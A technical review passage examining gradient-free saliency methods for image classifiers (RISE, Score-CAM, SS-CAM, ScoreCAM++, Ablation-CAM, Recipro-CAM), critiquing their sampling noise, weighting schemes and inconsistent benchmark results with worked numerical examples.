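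A guarantee that doesn't require knowing σ comes from Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, a variant of RISE that explains a network's internal representation of an image instead of a class probability. To keep the error at one pixel below t with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²).

According to the paper, its 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. By its formula, however, 3,000 masks only guarantee an error below about 0.03, and getting below 0.01 takes about 26,500 masks. The bound also leaves out the division by p, which doubles the error at p = 0.5, so RISE needs four times as many masks for the same guarantee. Such worst-case bounds are pessimistic, but they give no reason to think that a few thousand masks are enough to estimate the faint parts of a map reliably.

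### Do the maps converge?

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested this on ResNet-50 with 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They ran RISE three times on each photograph, each time with an independent set of up to 32,768 masks, four times the usual number. They counted a map as converged if the Euclidean distance between the maps from any two runs was below 2,000. With the standard 7 × 7 grid and a visibility of 0.5, only 389 maps converged.

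That figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Brunke and colleagues set it at the peak of the histogram of distances for those photographs and confirmed by eye that maps below it looked alike. A cut-off at the peak will usually leave many maps above it, whatever their overall quality. The distance is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what scale the maps were on. Over 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 2,000 is a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, which is impossible for scores near the 0–1 range of probabilities. The study is good evidence that some photographs need far more masks than others, but weak evidence that 61% of RISE maps are unusable.

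In one of the failures, a photograph of several goldfish stayed far from the cut-off at a visibility of 0.5. It converged at 0.1, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half of the image visible, at least one fish nearly always shows, so every mask gets a high score. If the class probability were 0.9 on every masked image, Ŝ(i, j) would be 0.9 times the share of masks that happened to show the pixel, divided by p. The map would then reflect only the random choice of masks and contain no information about the network.

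Sakowicz reached a much more favourable result with nearly the same settings. Across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, maps from repeated runs on ResNet-50 had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.9996 at 8,000 masks. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. But it is a lenient test for maps like these, as a smaller experiment in the same thesis shows. The table gives results for 142 photographs, each with a single object, averaged over eight combinations of grid and visibility. The last column is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the box drawn around the object.

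| Masks | SSIM between runs | Peak inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.957 | 75.9% |
| 500 | 0.991 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 85.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 86.6% |

With 100 masks, the runs are already 96% similar by this measure, but the peak misses the object in nearly a quarter of the maps. Increasing the number of masks to 4,000 changes only the sampling error, and this moves the peak onto the object in about another tenth of the maps.

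*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) adapted RISE to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and used a stricter measure, correlation, to compare maps from two independent draws of masks. The average correlation between the maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. A correlation of 0.06 implies that the noise has about 16 times the variance of the signal. In theory, 32 times as many masks should reduce that ratio to about 0.5 and give a correlation of 0.67, close to the observed value. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.95 would take roughly 9,000 masks. The check covers only a few forecasts, and its 18 × 36 grid has 648 cells, compared with 49 in standard RISE, so these mask counts do not carry over to photographs.

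Koprolin and colleagues also changed the estimator to subtract the average output from each output, and the average mask from each mask, before multiplying the two. This removes the offset that spoils the goldfish map. In the bird example, it also reduces the standard error of the comparison between branch and sky from 0.80/√N to 0.44/√N. Without this change, the same reduction would take more than three times as many masks.

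### Mask size and visibility

A finer grid can show more detail but needs more masks, because hiding one cell out of 256 usually changes the prediction less than hiding one out of 49, while the noise in each mask's term in the average stays about as large. Sakowicz found that about 300 masks were usually enough for a coarse grid, but that grids finer than 12 × 12 needed more than 10,000 to avoid noisy maps. Brunke and colleagues compared grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 and found that finer ones separated individual dogs better but had no consistent effect on the distance between runs, which grew for one photograph and shrank for another.

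A finer grid also does not reliably make the map more accurate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells a side on photographs of manufacturing defects. For the convolutional network DenseNet121, the deletion scores were 0.938, 0.960 and 0.939, where lower is better. The paper tested the finer grids on only 50 photographs and did not vary the number of masks, so extra sampling noise may have cancelled any gain from the finer detail.

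Sakowicz found that runs agree sooner when more of the image is visible, but that the maps then locate features less well. At p = 1, the first mask gives the final map, which is perfectly reproducible but uniform. Very low visibility wastes masks because some hide the entire image, about 12% of them with a 4 × 4 grid and p = 0.125. Sakowicz recommends keeping p between 0.2 and 0.5. Photographs with several objects of the same class may need a lower p, as the goldfish photograph did.

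Changing the visibility can also change the map that the runs converge to. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, the dog's eyes and snout had the lowest scores in Sakowicz's high-visibility maps, but not in the low-visibility ones. Those features also raise the probabilities of pug and Shih-Tzu, and when most of the dog is already visible, showing the face favors those breeds over the bull mastiff.

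### Smooth maps can still be noise

RISE's soft masks make its maps smooth whatever the network's output, as enlargement does for a CAM heatmap, so the smoothness is not a sign of quality. Reviewers sometimes treat it as one. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, credits the soft masks with producing "smooth, noise-free saliency maps".

A RISE map is a weighted sum of enlarged masks. The centres of neighbouring grid cells are more than 30 pixels apart after enlargement, so the value of any mask changes by less than 1/30 between adjacent pixels. Adjacent pixels therefore have almost the same value in every mask, and so almost the same score and sampling error. The error appears as soft patches about the size of a grid cell, rather than as isolated dots like those in a gradient map, and these patches are easy to mistake for parts of the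 scene.

The smoothness is thus an assumption built into the method. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) states it explicitly: a pixel close to an important pixel is often important too. This is reasonable for most photographs, but the map can't be evidence for it, because the method already assumes it. The GeoXplain maps came from masks enlarged in the same way, yet two of the maps made with 32 masks each had almost nothing in common. Stronger blurring makes the runs more alike, but Sakowicz found that it also tended to make the maps less accurate.

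The direct test for sampling noise is to run RISE again with new masks. Comparing a run with its own later stages is not enough. In the GeoXplain check, this self-correlation reached 1.00 at 1,024 masks, while the correlation between independent draws was still only 0.68. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) use repeated runs to measure the uncertainty of each pixel. They run RELAX ten times, mark the pixels that score above the average of each map, and treat a pixel as uncertain if its marking often changes between runs. A pixel whose score varies a lot but always stays above the average counts as reliably important.

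Repeating a run with new random masks reveals only sampling noise. Adding more masks does not remove missingness bias, which comes from the reference used to replace the masked pixels. Even after the maps had passed their convergence test, Brunke and colleagues found that the map for one image of a bird highlighted its left wing with one reference and its feet with another.

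## Score-CAM: using each channel as a mask

RISE needs thousands of masks because it draws them at random, regardless of the image. *Score-CAM* (Wang et al., 2020) takes its masks from the network instead. Each channel of a late layer marks the places where one visual pattern occurs. Score-CAM lays each channel over the image, measures how strongly the network still predicts the class, and uses that score as the channel's weight in a class activation map. The masks are the same on every run, so Score-CAM has no sampling noise.

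### From channels to a map

For an image X and a class c, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on X and keep the feature maps A_k of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image.
3. Rescale each enlarged map to the range 0 to 1: H_k = (A_k − min A_k) / (max A_k − min A_k).
4. Multiply the image by H_k, pixel by pixel. The image stays visible where the channel is most active and fades out elsewhere.
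5. Run the network on each masked image, record the class score and subtract the score of a reference image X_b: s_k = f_c(X · H_k) − f_c(X_b).
6. Turn these scores into weights that add up to one, using a softmax over the channels: α_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j).
7. Add up the original feature maps with these weights, L = ReLU( Σ α_k A_k ), and enlarge the result.

Score-CAM uses the activations only to mask the image. It changes nothing inside the network, which recomputes every layer's activations for each masked image. The score s_k therefore describes a region of the image, not the channel itself. *Poly-CAM* (2022) describes the score as an estimate of the contribution of the activation map's "spatial support". Two channels that are active in the same places to the same degree get the same weight, even if one responds to a pattern that counts against the class.

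Subtracting the reference score doesn't change the weights, because subtracting the same constant from every input to a softmax leaves its output unchanged. The final ReLU also has no effect if the layer's output has already passed through a ReLU, because the activations are then never negative and neither are the softmax weights, unlike Grad-CAM's.

Score-CAM needs one forward pass per channel and one for the original image, or 513 for VGG16 and 2,049 for ResNet-50. RISE uses about eight times as many on VGG16 and four times as many on ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM needs far fewer than Score-CAM. The masks do not depend on the class, so one set of passes gives the weights for every class. tf-keras-vis, a visualisation library, offers a faster version that uses only the channels whose activations vary most across the image.

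Like RISE, Score-CAM has to replace what it hides with a reference image. Wang and colleagues set this reference to zero, but they also normalise their images by subtracting ImageNet's mean colour, so a mask applied after that step fades the image to grey rather than black. *Poly-CAM* lists black, grey and blurred references in earlier work. Any of these can introduce missingness bias into the weights.

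### Saturation and false confidence

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not using gradients as weights. One is that gradients can saturate or be noisy. They illustrate this with a speckled map of pixel gradients, but that isn't direct evidence about Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient over a whole channel. Grad-CAM also takes the gradient of the class score before the softmax, so it avoids the flattening that occurs when a class probability is close to 1.

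Their other reason is what they call false confidence: a channel can have a higher Grad-CAM weight than another yet contribute less to the network's output. They picked channels at random, masked the image with each and recorded how much the class score rose above that of the blank reference. In their example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the largest weight, which highlights the animal's head, raised the score the least.

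The two measures of importance disagree here, but the example doesn't show which is right. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to a channel while the rest of the image is present, whereas the masked image shows the effect of a region alone, on a background the network rarely sees. A head might add little on its own but a great deal once the body is visible. *Poly-CAM* proposes weights that also count how far the probability falls when the same region is hidden from an otherwise intact image. Wang and colleagues don't report how often false confidence occurs, so the example shows only that it can happen.

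### The tests on VGG16

The main comparison used VGG16 and 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Wang and colleagues changed the usual average-drop test by blanking half the pixels in every image, so that a method could not score well just by highlighting everything.

They tested localisation on 500 other images, each with a single box around the target object, which filled no more than half of the frame. They introduced the energy-based pointing game to measure this, dividing the sum of the map's values inside the box by the sum over the whole map. The table includes a method that finds a mask by optimisation.

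| Method | Average drop (%) | Increase in confidence (%) | Share of map inside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 63.5 | 5.29 | 56.1 |
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 | 36.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 49.3 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 63.7 |

Score-CAM led by a wide margin on all three measures and by a smaller margin on insertion and deletion. On insertion, it scored 0.386, against 0.357 for Grad-CAM and 0.346 for Grad-CAM++. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.077, against 0.089 for Grad-CAM and 0.082 for Grad-CAM++. The insertion and deletion comparison did not include RISE.

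The average drop somewhat favours Score-CAM because the test masks the image with a map, much as Score-CAM does to choose its weights. The share inside the box penalises any constant background level in a map. RISE adds such a level to every region, which may be why it scored below even the plain gradient map (41.3%).

For the sanity check, Wang and colleagues randomised the network's weights layer by layer from the output down, and the saliency maps from Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ all changed. They show this in pictures but don't measure it. The early stage, when only VGG16's dense layers are random, is the informative one because the feature maps are still intact, so the saliency map can change only through the channel weights.

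Wang and colleagues compared maps from nine methods by eye and judged that Score-CAM's had much less random noise than those of RISE, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They also say the localisation result supports this judgement, but a map can put most of its weight inside a bounding box and still be patchy there, or correctly mark something outside the box.

The Score-CAM paper also suggests that noise in the map indicates how good the classifier is. Its evidence is a pair of maps, one from a VGG16 with 22.0% accuracy and a more focused one from a fine-tuned VGG16 with 90.1%. Bhusal and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite, at least for gradient maps, since their cleaner maps came from less accurate networks.

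### How much do the weights matter?

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) criticises the softmax over classes, not the one in Score-CAM, but it also gives two conditions that the weights in any class activation map should meet. Their relative sizes should reflect how important the channels are, and their signs should show whether each channel counts for or against the class. Score-CAM fails the second condition because its softmax makes every weight positive. Whether the sizes reflect importance depends on what goes into the softmax.

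If the scores are class probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so two weights differ by at most a factor of exp(1), about 2.72. In the false-confidence example, the largest and smallest Grad-CAM weights are 0.035 and 0.021. For two Score-CAM weights to have the same ratio, one masked image would need a probability 0.51 higher than the other.

Take a layer with 512 channels in which one masked image gets a probability of 1 and the other 511 get 0. No ranking could be clearer. The weights are

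- e / (e + 511) = 0.00529 for the channel that scores 1
- 1 / (e + 511) = 0.00195 for each of the others.

In a plain average, every channel has a weight of 1/512, which is also 0.00195. The whole map works out as

L = 0.9967 · (plain average of all channels) + 0.0033 · A_1,

where A_1 is the important channel. A cell where only A_1 is active would be 2.7 times as bright as in the plain average. But where 50 channels are equally active, A_1 among them, the cell gains only about 3%. The map is practically the same as one made without looking at the scores at all.

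Other sets of scores can move the weights further from equality, up to a maximum when about 38% of the channels score 1 and the rest score 0. Even then, the softmax shifts only 24.5% of the total weight from the unimportant channels to the important ones.

When the weights are nearly equal, a region's brightness depends mostly on how many channels are active there and how strongly. Suppose that in the bird photograph from the earlier sections, four channels are active with equal strength, each on exactly one region. The third column gives each region's brightness in the Score-CAM map. The last column gives the brightness when a duplicate of the branch channel is added.

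| Region | Probability when only this region is visible | Brightness, one channel each | Brightness, two channels on the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.345 | 0.288 |
| Body | 0.32 | 0.261 | 0.217 |
| Branch | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.332 |
| Sky | 0.03 | 0.195 | 0.163 |

One extra channel makes the branch the brightest part of the map, although the network gives the species a probability of only 0.05 from the branch alone. If the weights were the probabilities themselves, the branch would reach 0.10 and the head 0.60.

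The published method may not work this way. Wang and colleagues define f as a function that returns probabilities, and they recommend using values taken after the softmax. But their algorithm box describes f_c as the logit of class c, which is the score before the softmax. *Poly-CAM* takes the scores to be probabilities.

Logits have no fixed range, so the limit of e no longer applies, and the weight can instead become too concentrated in a few channels. If one of 512 channels has a logit 5 above the others, it gets 23% of the total weight. If its logit is 10 above, it gets 98%, and the map shows little besides that channel.

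Software differs on this point too:

- TorchCAM, a library for the PyTorch framework, applies the softmax over channels to the network's raw output, which for most image classifiers means logits.
- InterpretDL uses the class probability of each masked image directly as the weight, with no softmax over channels.
- tf-keras-vis does the same as InterpretDL.

In the 512-channel case, these last two would return only the important channel, while the formula with probabilities returns almost the plain average. A result for "Score-CAM" is therefore hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

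In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a dog and a cat, VGG16 gave "bull mastiff" 49.6% and "tiger cat" 0.2%, and Score-CAM's maps for the two classes highlighted the right animals. Under the probability reading, if no masked version of the photograph had raised "tiger cat" above 10%, the channel weights for that class would differ by at most 11%. The map would then be close to a plain average of the channels, which is the same for every class. So either some masks raised the cat's probability a great deal, perhaps by hiding the dog, or the code used something other than the formula with probabilities.

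Wang and colleagues did compare the two kinds of score on another photograph. For the class "tiger cat", logits highlighted both the dog and the cat, while the values after the softmax highlighted only the cat. But their tables don't include a map with all weights equal, and comparing Score-CAM with one would show how much of its performance comes from the scores.

### SS-CAM: averaging over noisy masks

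Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) thought Score-CAM's maps were still noisy and spread too far beyond the object, so in *SS-CAM* they applied the idea of SmoothGrad to Score-CAM. SS-CAM makes N noisy copies of each masked image, runs the network on all of them and weights the channel by the average score. SS-CAM(1) adds the noise to the feature map before multiplying it by the image, while SS-CAM(2) adds it to the masked image.

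SS-CAM changes only the weights. It sums the same feature maps as Score-CAM, so it cannot separate the animal from the grass in a channel that is active on both. It also reintroduces the randomness that Score-CAM avoided and multiplies the number of masked passes by N. VGG16 needs 5,120 masked passes per image with N = 10, the value used for most of the measurements, and 17,920 with N = 35, the value used for the pictures.

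The noise is far stronger than in SmoothGrad. Its standard deviation is 2, while the rescaled masks range from 0 to 1. If the noise obscures the differences between masks, it should make the channel scores more similar and bring the map even closer to a plain average.

The abstract claims that SS-CAM outperforms Score-CAM on faithfulness and localisation, but the results hardly support this. The insertion and deletion scores come from a single photograph of a coonhound, on which SS-CAM(1) improved insertion from 59.4% to 70.0% but worsened deletion from 28.3% to 44.0%. Over 2,000 images on VGG16, the average drop was 90.07% for Score-CAM, 89.01% for SS-CAM(1) and 90.17% for SS-CAM(2). In a direct comparison with Score-CAM, SS-CAM(1) won on 49.8% of images and SS-CAM(2) on 47.8%.

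The localisation results were no clearer. On VGG16, the share of the map inside the object's box went from 40.10% to 40.27% with one version of SS-CAM and to 39.70% with the other. On SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, SS-CAM(1) lowered the share from 39.56% to 37.07%.

SS-CAM(2) did better than Score-CAM in a study of ten participants with no background in deep learning. They looked at maps of 250 images and chose the one that explained the object best. They preferred SS-CAM(2) in 20.6% of responses and Score-CAM in 14.9%. These results are evidence of which maps look convincing to people, but they don't show which parts of the image the network used.

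### ScoreCAM++: a tanh in place of rescaling

Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable or Deceptive?*, changed the feature maps as well as the weights. Their method, ScoreCAM++, replaces the rescaling in step 3 with the tanh function, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive inputs. It also applies the tanh to the feature maps in the final sum:

L = ReLU( Σ α_k tanh(A_k) ).

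Mitra and colleagues describe this as gating that pushes high activations towards 1 and suppresses low ones, which should sharpen the contrast between them, but it reduces the contrast in a channel with large activations. In the earlier example, where a channel has an activation of 5 on an animal's fur and 2 on the grass, Score-CAM leaves the grass 40% as bright as the fur. ScoreCAM++ makes it 96% as bright, because tanh(5) is 0.9999 and tanh(2) is 0.964.

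ScoreCAM++ does suppress channels that are weak everywhere. If a channel peaks at 0.2, Score-CAM rescales it to a full-strength mask, whereas the tanh in ScoreCAM++ leaves the peak at about 0.2, so the image stays mostly hidden. How ScoreCAM++ changes a map therefore depends on how large the network's activations are.

The reported improvements are large. On 2,000 ImageNet images, ScoreCAM++ lowered the average drop from 12.75% to 7.28% on VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, and from 8.48% to 4.17% on ResNet-18. It raised the increase-in-confidence score from 26.75% to 38.25% on VGG-19 and from 31.15% to 43.75% on ResNet-18.

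A further experiment on VGG-19 separated the effects of the two changes. With the tanh applied only to the masks, which affects the weights, the average drop was 9.76%. Applying it to the final sum as well lowered the drop to 4.28%. So most of the gain came from reshaping the map's brightness, not from ranking the channels better. When Mitra and colleagues replaced the tanh with other functions, the sigmoid, which also flattens strong activations, gave the next best average drop.

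A map with more bright area preserves more of the image, and that alone can reduce the average drop. Mitra and colleagues rightly point out that size isn't the whole explanation, because Augmented Grad-CAM++ highlighted larger regions than their method and still had an average drop of 12.93%. But in their reverse test, which removes the highlighted region and measures the fall in the class's logit, Augmented Grad-CAM++ scored 9.08, second only to ScoreCAM++ at 9.65. Score-CAM scored 7.89, about the same as Grad-CAM's 7.81.

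### Score-CAM's lead in later papers

The follow-up papers also retested Score-CAM against Grad-CAM. All the rows below use 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set.

| Source | Network | Average drop, Grad-CAM (%) | Average drop, Score-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VGG16 | 47.8 | 31.5 |
| Wang, Naidu and colleagues | VGG16 | 89.69 | 90.07 |
| Mitra and colleagues | VGG-19 | 12.51 | 12.75 |
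| Mitra and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 9.77 | 8.48 |

Score-CAM's lead of 16 points appears only in the paper that introduced it. In the later papers, Grad-CAM did very slightly better on VGG16 and VGG-19. The same method on the same network has an average drop of 31.5% in one paper and 90.07% in another, although the two papers share a first author. The tests must differ in a way the papers do not explain. Within Mitra and colleagues' paper, ScoreCAM++ has an average drop of 7.28% in the main results and 4.28% in the follow-up experiment, on the same network and dataset. This three-point gap is larger than any difference between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM in their ImageNet tests of VGG16 and VGG-19.

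Score-CAM's localisation advantage over Grad-CAM on VGG16 also shrank, from 15.6 points in the original test to 0.15 in the SS-CAM paper. Wang, Naidu and colleagues drew their images at random and do not mention leaving out large objects. Large objects should raise the share inside the box for every method, yet Score-CAM's share fell from 63.7% to 40.1%.

Eshghi and colleagues warn that papers on class activation maps often measure faithfulness and localisation under different protocols. For Score-CAM, the protocol seems to matter more than the choice between gradients and masks.

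## Ablation-CAM and Recipro-CAM: switching off parts of one layer

Score-CAM masks the image and reruns the whole network for every channel. Ablation-CAM and Recipro-CAM leave the image unchanged, set activations in one layer to zero, and rerun only the layers after it. Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time, while Recipro-CAM switches off every location except one.

### Ablation-CAM: removing one channel

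Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed the method in response to criticism of gradient-based maps. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps A_k of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer, and the class score S_c.
2. Set channel k to zero at every location, run the remaining layers and record the new class score, S_c,k.
3. Use the relative fall in the score as the channel's weight: α_k = (S_c − S_c,k) / S_c.
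4. Repeat for every channel and compute L = ReLU( Σ α_k A_k ).

If removing a channel lowers the score from 10 to 8, its weight is 0.2. If removing it raises the score from 10 to 11, its weight is −0.1. Unlike Score-CAM's softmax weights, these weights can be negative and so count against the class. Dividing by S_c scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change the finished map if S_c is positive. If S_c is negative, the division reverses the sign of every weight, and the map shows the evidence against the class.

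Zeroing a channel is a large change, so it can reveal the importance of a saturated feature. If a channel's mean activation m is 3 and the score is min(m, 1), the Grad-CAM weight is 0. Removing the channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the Ablation-CAM weight is 1.

To test the maps, Desai and Ramaswamy kept a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels and measured the average drop in class probability on the ImageNet validation set. These figures come from their supplement, which includes AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers.

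| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM (%) | Grad-CAM (%) | Grad-CAM++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 | 60.01 |
| VGG16 | 50% | 34.45 | 40.28 | 53.29 |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.19 | 81.32 | 79.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01 | 31.70 | not tested |

Ablation-CAM leads by four to six points on VGG16 and AlexNet, which end in three dense layers, but by less than one point on ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this smaller lead because ResNet-50 has no such stack of dense layers. Grad-CAM++ does far worse than Grad-CAM on VGG16, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute its earlier lead to the larger areas it highlights, an advantage that disappears when a fixed share of pixels is kept.

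The Ablation-CAM paper also describes an imperceptible change to a photograph that cut VGG16's probability for "boxer" from 42% to 0.02%. Ablation-CAM's map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which the paper counts as robustness. It could equally be a weakness, since the map hardly changed when the network's answer changed completely. The example doesn't settle which, because the feature maps may still have contained evidence for a boxer while another class scored higher.

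### Recipro-CAM: keeping one location

Byun and Lee (2022) designed *Recipro-CAM* to be a gradient-free method fast enough for deployed systems. They take the feature maps of one layer, keep all the channels at a single location and set everything else to zero. The remaining layers then compute a class probability, which becomes the saliency map's value at that location. They repeat this for every location, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

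The number of passes depends on the grid's size rather than the number of channels. ResNet-50 ends in a 7 × 7 grid, so Recipro-CAM needs 49 partial passes, each through only a pooling step and one dense layer. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one graphics card, it averaged 13.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.0 for Grad-CAM and 2,039.7 for Score-CAM.

Byun and Lee's main measure of quality was ADCC, which combines average drop with the map's complexity and coherency. Complexity is the map's average brightness, and coherency is its similarity to a second map, made after fading the image with the first map. Lower complexity and higher ADCC are better.

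| Network | Method | Average drop (%) | Complexity (%) | ADCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| VGG16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| VGG16 | Recipro-CAM | 21.51 | 27.48 | 80.27 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 42.05 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Recipro-CAM | 15.69 | 32.90 | 80.84 |

On both networks, methods with brighter maps on average have a lower average drop. Recipro-CAM also had the highest ADCC on ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and two ResNeXt networks, which are variants of ResNet. VGG16 is the exception, and the published version, *ReciproCAM* (2024), reports the same result. For this comparison, Byun and Lee ran only their own method and took the other scores from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, so small differences may reflect the set-up.

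OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, selects ReciproCAM automatically for convolutional networks. Pham lists "not reproducible" as the method's limitation but doesn't explain why. The procedure has no random step, and Byun and Lee released their code.

### When the maps coincide

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, it is possible to work out both maps exactly. With Z locations, class weights w_k and a constant b, the class score is

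S_c = b + Σ_k w_k · m_k, where m_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j).

In a small example, the layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, and b = 0. Channel 1 has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), a mean of 1 and a class weight of 3. Channel 2 has rows (0, 0) and (4, 4), a mean of 2 and a class weight of 1. The class score is 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5. The ordinary CAM, 3 · A_1 + 1 · A_2, has rows (12, 0) and (4, 4).

For Ablation-CAM, removing channel 1 lowers the score from 5 to 2, which gives a weight of 3/5 = 0.6. Removing channel 2 lowers it to 3, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. In general, removing channel k takes away exactly w_k · m_k, so

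α_k = w_k · m_k / S_c.

Ablation-CAM weights each channel by its class weight times its mean activation. The map has the rows (2.4, 0) and (1.6, 1.6). The bottom cells are 67% as bright as the top left one, compared with 33% in the CAM, because channel 2 gets extra weight for being active over a wider area. Dividing the fall in the score by the channel's total activation, Z · m_k, would remove this effect and give exactly Grad-CAM's weights, w_k / Z. On ResNet-50's last layer, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM therefore differ only by a factor of m_k per channel, which fits the near tie in Desai and Ramaswamy's test.

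For Recipro-CAM, keep only the top left location. Channel 1 now averages 4/4 = 1 and channel 2 averages 0, so the class score is 3. The top right location gives 0 and each bottom one gives 1. In general, the score with only location (i, j) left is

r(i, j) = b + (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j).

This is the ordinary CAM divided by Z, plus a constant. Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 removes the division and the constant, leaving the CAM. Grad-CAM's weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and its map has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), the same as Recipro-CAM's. In such a network, a gradient-free and a gradient-based method can produce the same map at the last layer, and avoiding gradients then makes the map neither more faithful nor less noisy.

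The match is exact only for raw class scores and before any ReLU. Byun and Lee record the probability after the softmax, which makes weaker locations fainter. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, and one location adds 2 points to the class score, another adds 1 and a third adds nothing, with all other class scores at zero. The probabilities are about 0.73%, 0.27% and 0.10%. After rescaling, the location that adds 1 point is only 27% as bright as the one that adds 2. The softmax also lowers the value of a location that supports competing classes.

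The final rescaling has a larger effect on locations with negative values. If a map has the values 6, 2, 0 and −2, Grad-CAM's ReLU followed by division by the maximum gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. Recipro-CAM's rescaling gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so more of the image stays visible in a test of average drop. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average drop was twice Recipro-CAM's. If both methods used the output of the last block, they started from the same weighted sum, so the gap must have come from the softmax, the rescaling or differences between the two test set-ups.

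Byun and Lee also tried a soft 3 × 3 Gaussian mask in place of a single location, and ADCC changed by less than 0.2 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They conclude that the channels at a single location accurately represent the part of the image it covers. But with a linear head and raw scores, a Gaussian mask produces a slightly blurred CAM, so the small change is unsurprising.

All these identities concern cells of the last feature maps. Treating those cells as regions of the photograph requires a further assumption. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "a huge leap of trust", but accepts that convolutional networks roughly preserve location.

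### Other heads and earlier layers

Some networks feed the last feature maps into one dense layer without averaging them. Every cell of every channel then has its own class weight, w_k(i, j), and Recipro-CAM on raw scores gives b + Σ_k w_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j). Apart from the constant b, this is HiResCAM's product of gradients and activations. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that HiResCAM reflects the locations such a network used, and that Grad-CAM, which averages the weights over all locations, lacks this guarantee.

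The methods give different results in VGG16 because the ReLUs between its dense layers mean the score is no longer a sum of contributions from individual locations. The results can all be correct and still differ, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the full set of activations, Ablation-CAM removes one channel from that set, and Recipro-CAM starts with almost all of the layer switched off.

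Recipro-CAM has an advantage over Ablation-CAM here because it scores each location separately. Ablation-CAM went wrong on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network with a blind strip. Recipro-CAM would give every blind cell in that network the same value, because the dense layers receive nothing from any of them. Rescaling might leave the strip grey instead of black, but it could not create a false outline of the animal there.

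Even ResNet-50 is no longer linear after earlier layers, because more convolutions and ReLUs follow. A filter that responds to an edge needs activations on both sides of it. Recipro-CAM leaves one point surrounded by zeros, so the filter may not respond, or may respond to the artificial border. Earlier layers also require more computation. One stage earlier, ResNet-50 has a 14 × 14 grid, so Recipro-CAM needs 196 passes, each through the whole last stage. Gradient-free maps may still be worth the extra computation there, because according to *Relevance-CAM*, gradients in intermediate layers are erratic enough to make gradient-based CAMs noisy.

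### What a zero means to the later layers

Setting an activation to zero removes its contribution if the head is linear. Otherwise, zero acts as a reference value, like the black or grey that replaces hidden pixels. Zero is normal for a single unit after a ReLU, since many units are off on any given image. But a 7 × 7 layer with every channel off at 48 of its 49 locations is unlike anything that occurred in training. The network's response may then depend mostly on the constants in the later layers, and the resulting error is a form of missingness bias inside the network. Ablation-CAM changes the layer less because it leaves all the other channels intact, though zeroing a channel that is active on nearly every image could also create an unusual state.

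Redundant channels cause a different problem. Suppose two channels have mean activations m_1 = m_2 = 1. In one possible head, either channel is enough for the full score, while in another, both are necessary.

| Head | Full score | Score after removing one channel | Score with one channel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(m_1 + m_2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(m_1 + m_2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, Ablation-CAM gives both channels a weight of 0, although removing them together would lower the score to 0. In the second, it gives both a weight of 1. Keeping only one part at a time has the opposite problem, because it can miss parts that the network needs together. Recipro-CAM does this with locations, so if the network needs both a head and a body, each may score 0 on its own.

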